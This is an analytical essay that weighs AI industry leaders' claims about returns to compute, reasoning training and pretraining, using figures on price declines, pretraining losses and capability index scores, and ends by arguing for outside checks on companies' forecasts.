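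Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and his argument is stronger if progress soon requires millions of chips. DeepSeek was also a competitor of his company, Anthropic. These interests don't make his remark about small budgets less credible, because outside estimates put the cost of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training at only about $1 million.

### OpenAI's staff on longer thinking

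When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, its researcher Noam Brown said the company was aiming for models that think about one problem for hours, days or even weeks. A model writing continuously at 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens in a day and 21 million in a week. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested models with budgets of 10 million tokens on mathematics and 100 million on a simulated network attack. These budgets are on the scale Brown described, although agents don't write all those tokens in one sequence.

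Brown's aim is worthwhile only if the extra time keeps improving results. Extra time helped most models on FrontierMath but hardly changed HealthBench scores. The aim therefore looks achievable for some kinds of work, but a week of thinking may not be worthwhile for every question.

The chart OpenAI researchers showed at o3's launch in April 2025 was evidence that returns to reasoning training had not yet flattened. It didn't show how many more tenfold increases in compute would help or what they would cost.

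### Altman on logarithms and value

In February 2025, Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, set out an economic argument for continuing to spend:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
3. As intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows "super-exponentially".

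OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". His forecast is about how much compute is worth buying. Its first premise is a log-linear relationship, in which each further gain needs a multiple of the resources. Ord also accepts this relationship but treats it as a warning, because he and Altman disagree about what the gain is worth.

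An invented example shows how much the argument depends on the third premise. Each step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, and the columns give the total value of the resulting model under different assumptions.

| Step | Cost | Value if each step adds $200 million | Value if each step triples it | Value if the multiplier itself grows (3, 9, 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
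| 2 | $100 million | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $1 billion | $500 million | $900 million | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | $700 million | $2.7 billion | $72.9 billion |

Step 2 pays for itself in every column. Step 3 costs another $900 million, but adds only $200 million of value in the first case and $600 million in the second. Even exponential growth in value is therefore not enough if value only triples while cost rises tenfold. In general, if value is multiplied by m for each tenfold increase in resources R, then

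value ∝ R^s, where s = log10(m)

Investment can keep growing indefinitely only if value rises at least as fast as cost (s ≥ 1). Super-exponential growth in value guarantees that this eventually happens, so Altman's conclusion depends on either that strong premise or something else that brings costs down.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so outsiders can't test the third premise directly. Task length is a rough substitute. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer when algorithms stay the same. If a task's value is proportional to its length, s is only about 0.45. For value to keep pace with cost, a task twice as long would have to be worth about 4.6 times as much.

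Better algorithms change this calculation. The time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If value is proportional to task length, it would outgrow spending at those rates. So Altman could be right about investment even if value grows more slowly than *Three Observations* claims, as long as algorithms keep improving this quickly. This comparison leaves out failed tasks and the cost of checking them.

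### Who would collect the value?

A company has to pay for chips from revenue or investors' money, and the "socioeconomic value" in Altman's essay includes benefits the company can't charge for. Altman suggests that AI might resemble the transistor, whose gains spread through the whole economy, and notes that people now rarely think about transistor companies. That outcome would be good for society, but it would give investors less reason to fund ever larger training runs.

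The second observation makes the money even harder to recover, because if the price of a capability falls tenfold in a year, its developer has little time to earn back the cost before rivals offer the same thing for much less. Roodman estimates that the price of brand-new capabilities falls even faster, by 75-fold a year. Customers gain from waiting, unless having the best model immediately is worth a large premium.

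OpenAI later argued that revenue from stronger models pays for the next round of compute. This argument addresses the gap by using money the company receives. If revenue and compute triple together, s = 1 in the formula, meaning that revenue grows no faster than compute. Cheaper chips would improve the margin somewhat, but Ord's doubt about whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute still applies.

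### How Altman's observations have held up

Altman's forecast that prices would fall tenfold a year has held up well, since later estimates for a fixed benchmark score range from five- to 13-fold a year. His supporting example is less solid. He put the fall in price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 at about 150-fold, which is around 55-fold a year if it took 15 months. Amodei compared GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model released 15 months later, and found that the price was roughly tenfold lower, a fall of about sixfold a year.

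Investment has also kept growing, as the third observation implied, though 22 months is a short test of a claim about exponential growth. The first observation holds up less well across models built with different methods. o3 outscored GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index despite a worse pretraining loss, and Anthropic says it has advanced the frontier with models that took less compute than Grok 4. The logarithmic relationship describes the gains from adding resources to a given method, and changing the method can matter more.

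Altman's essay also forecasts that by 2035 anyone should be able to call on intellectual capacity equivalent to that of everyone alive in 2025. Altman gives no derivation, but if prices fell tenfold every year for ten years, the total fall would be 10 billion-fold, a figure slightly larger than the world's population. If he reached the forecast this way, it assumes that prices will keep falling at the current rate for a full decade. Roodman found that prices fall more slowly as a capability ages, with the rate dropping to 4.7-fold a year after two years. At that pace, prices would fall about 5 million-fold in ten years, more than a thousand times less.

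### What Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026

Kaplan's December 2026 post is partly about how much capability reinforcement learning can still add. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Kaplan objected that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he argued that developers whose pretraining was capped would turn to smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. The relevant quantity is therefore how much capability this training adds at a fixed pretraining loss.

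For example, 机器之心 gives the same loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Most of the gain came with 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Both comparisons include the benefit of longer answers, so neither shows how much the training contributes by itself, which is Ord's question.

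Kaplan was arguing against a rival's proposal and had reason to choose examples in which loss and capability diverge. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the two diverge across openly available reasoning models. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether the loss came from code, web text or other data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap made developers put all their effort into later training and inference. Still, the result supports Kaplan's claim that a great deal of progress can happen outside pretraining.

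Kaplan had expressed a similar view in a 2025 talk. According to an anonymous online summary, *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he said that performance improves predictably with more compute in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Predictable gains can still level off, though, and Khatri and colleagues accurately forecast the later part of their training runs using curves with definite ceilings.

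OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is more optimistic about pretraining. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that OpenAI "could conceivably see" a rapid succession of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027, similar to AI's recent advances in mathematics. This assumes that AI can test ideas about pretraining without too much compute. Unlike a proof, which can be checked without a data centre, a new training method may work at small scale and fail at a larger one. The predicted date hasn't arrived, and the phrase "could conceivably" makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

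Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. A forecast that loss will fall is therefore not a forecast that returns to longer reasoning will improve, although a better base model may improve them.

### An insider who expected a limit

Some people with inside experience predicted limits. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to learn from. Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a rival company, so he too had a commercial interest. He didn't predict that reasoning would reach the same limit.

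For about a year the evidence looked consistent with this. OpenAI's pretraining losses improved little outside GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. 机器之心 reports that the loss then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased Anthropic model in November. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining had not plateaued. Sutskever may have been right about the supply of ordinary web text, but developers found other ways to improve their base models.

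### How far ahead can insiders see?

Anthropic's figures give an idea of what its staff know before outsiders do. The table compares each of three unreleased models with a released Claude model.

| Month of the internal model (2026) | Released model for comparison | Released model's loss | Released model's index score | Internal model's loss | Internal model's index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
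| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal model from September outscored Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model that Anthropic had released by early December. The August model had almost reached Fable 5.2's loss. By December, staff had known for at least two months about results that customers could not yet get. This helps them predict the next release but adds little to a forecast for 2030. Insiders' knowledge of how scores respond to more training may be more useful, and companies seldom publish it.

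机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the index doesn't compare the two companies on equal terms.

Some disclosures are more credible because they could hurt the company that makes them. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer view of its position, but he considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. Kaplan's statement that Anthropic's leading models used relatively little compute could also help rivals, and it weakens the idea that only companies with the largest budgets can compete. But the statement also supported Anthropic's position on regulation. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for the compute threshold that defines large developers to be lowered tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP.

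Company leaders' spending forecasts are partly statements of intent, because the leaders control the budgets. Their plans can change. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced in late November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. An outsider extrapolating from the company's past growth could not have known about that decision. If the delay caused a pause in progress, that would not mean returns had fallen.

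Outside checks would make such claims more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how companies allocate their compute. It also describes plans to embed evaluators from several organisations at Anthropic, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. For reasoning training, the most useful figures would be the compute used for each model generation and its scores at equal token budgets. Until companies publish those, their reports of past spending and results deserve much more weight than their forecasts of how much the next tenfold increase will improve performance.
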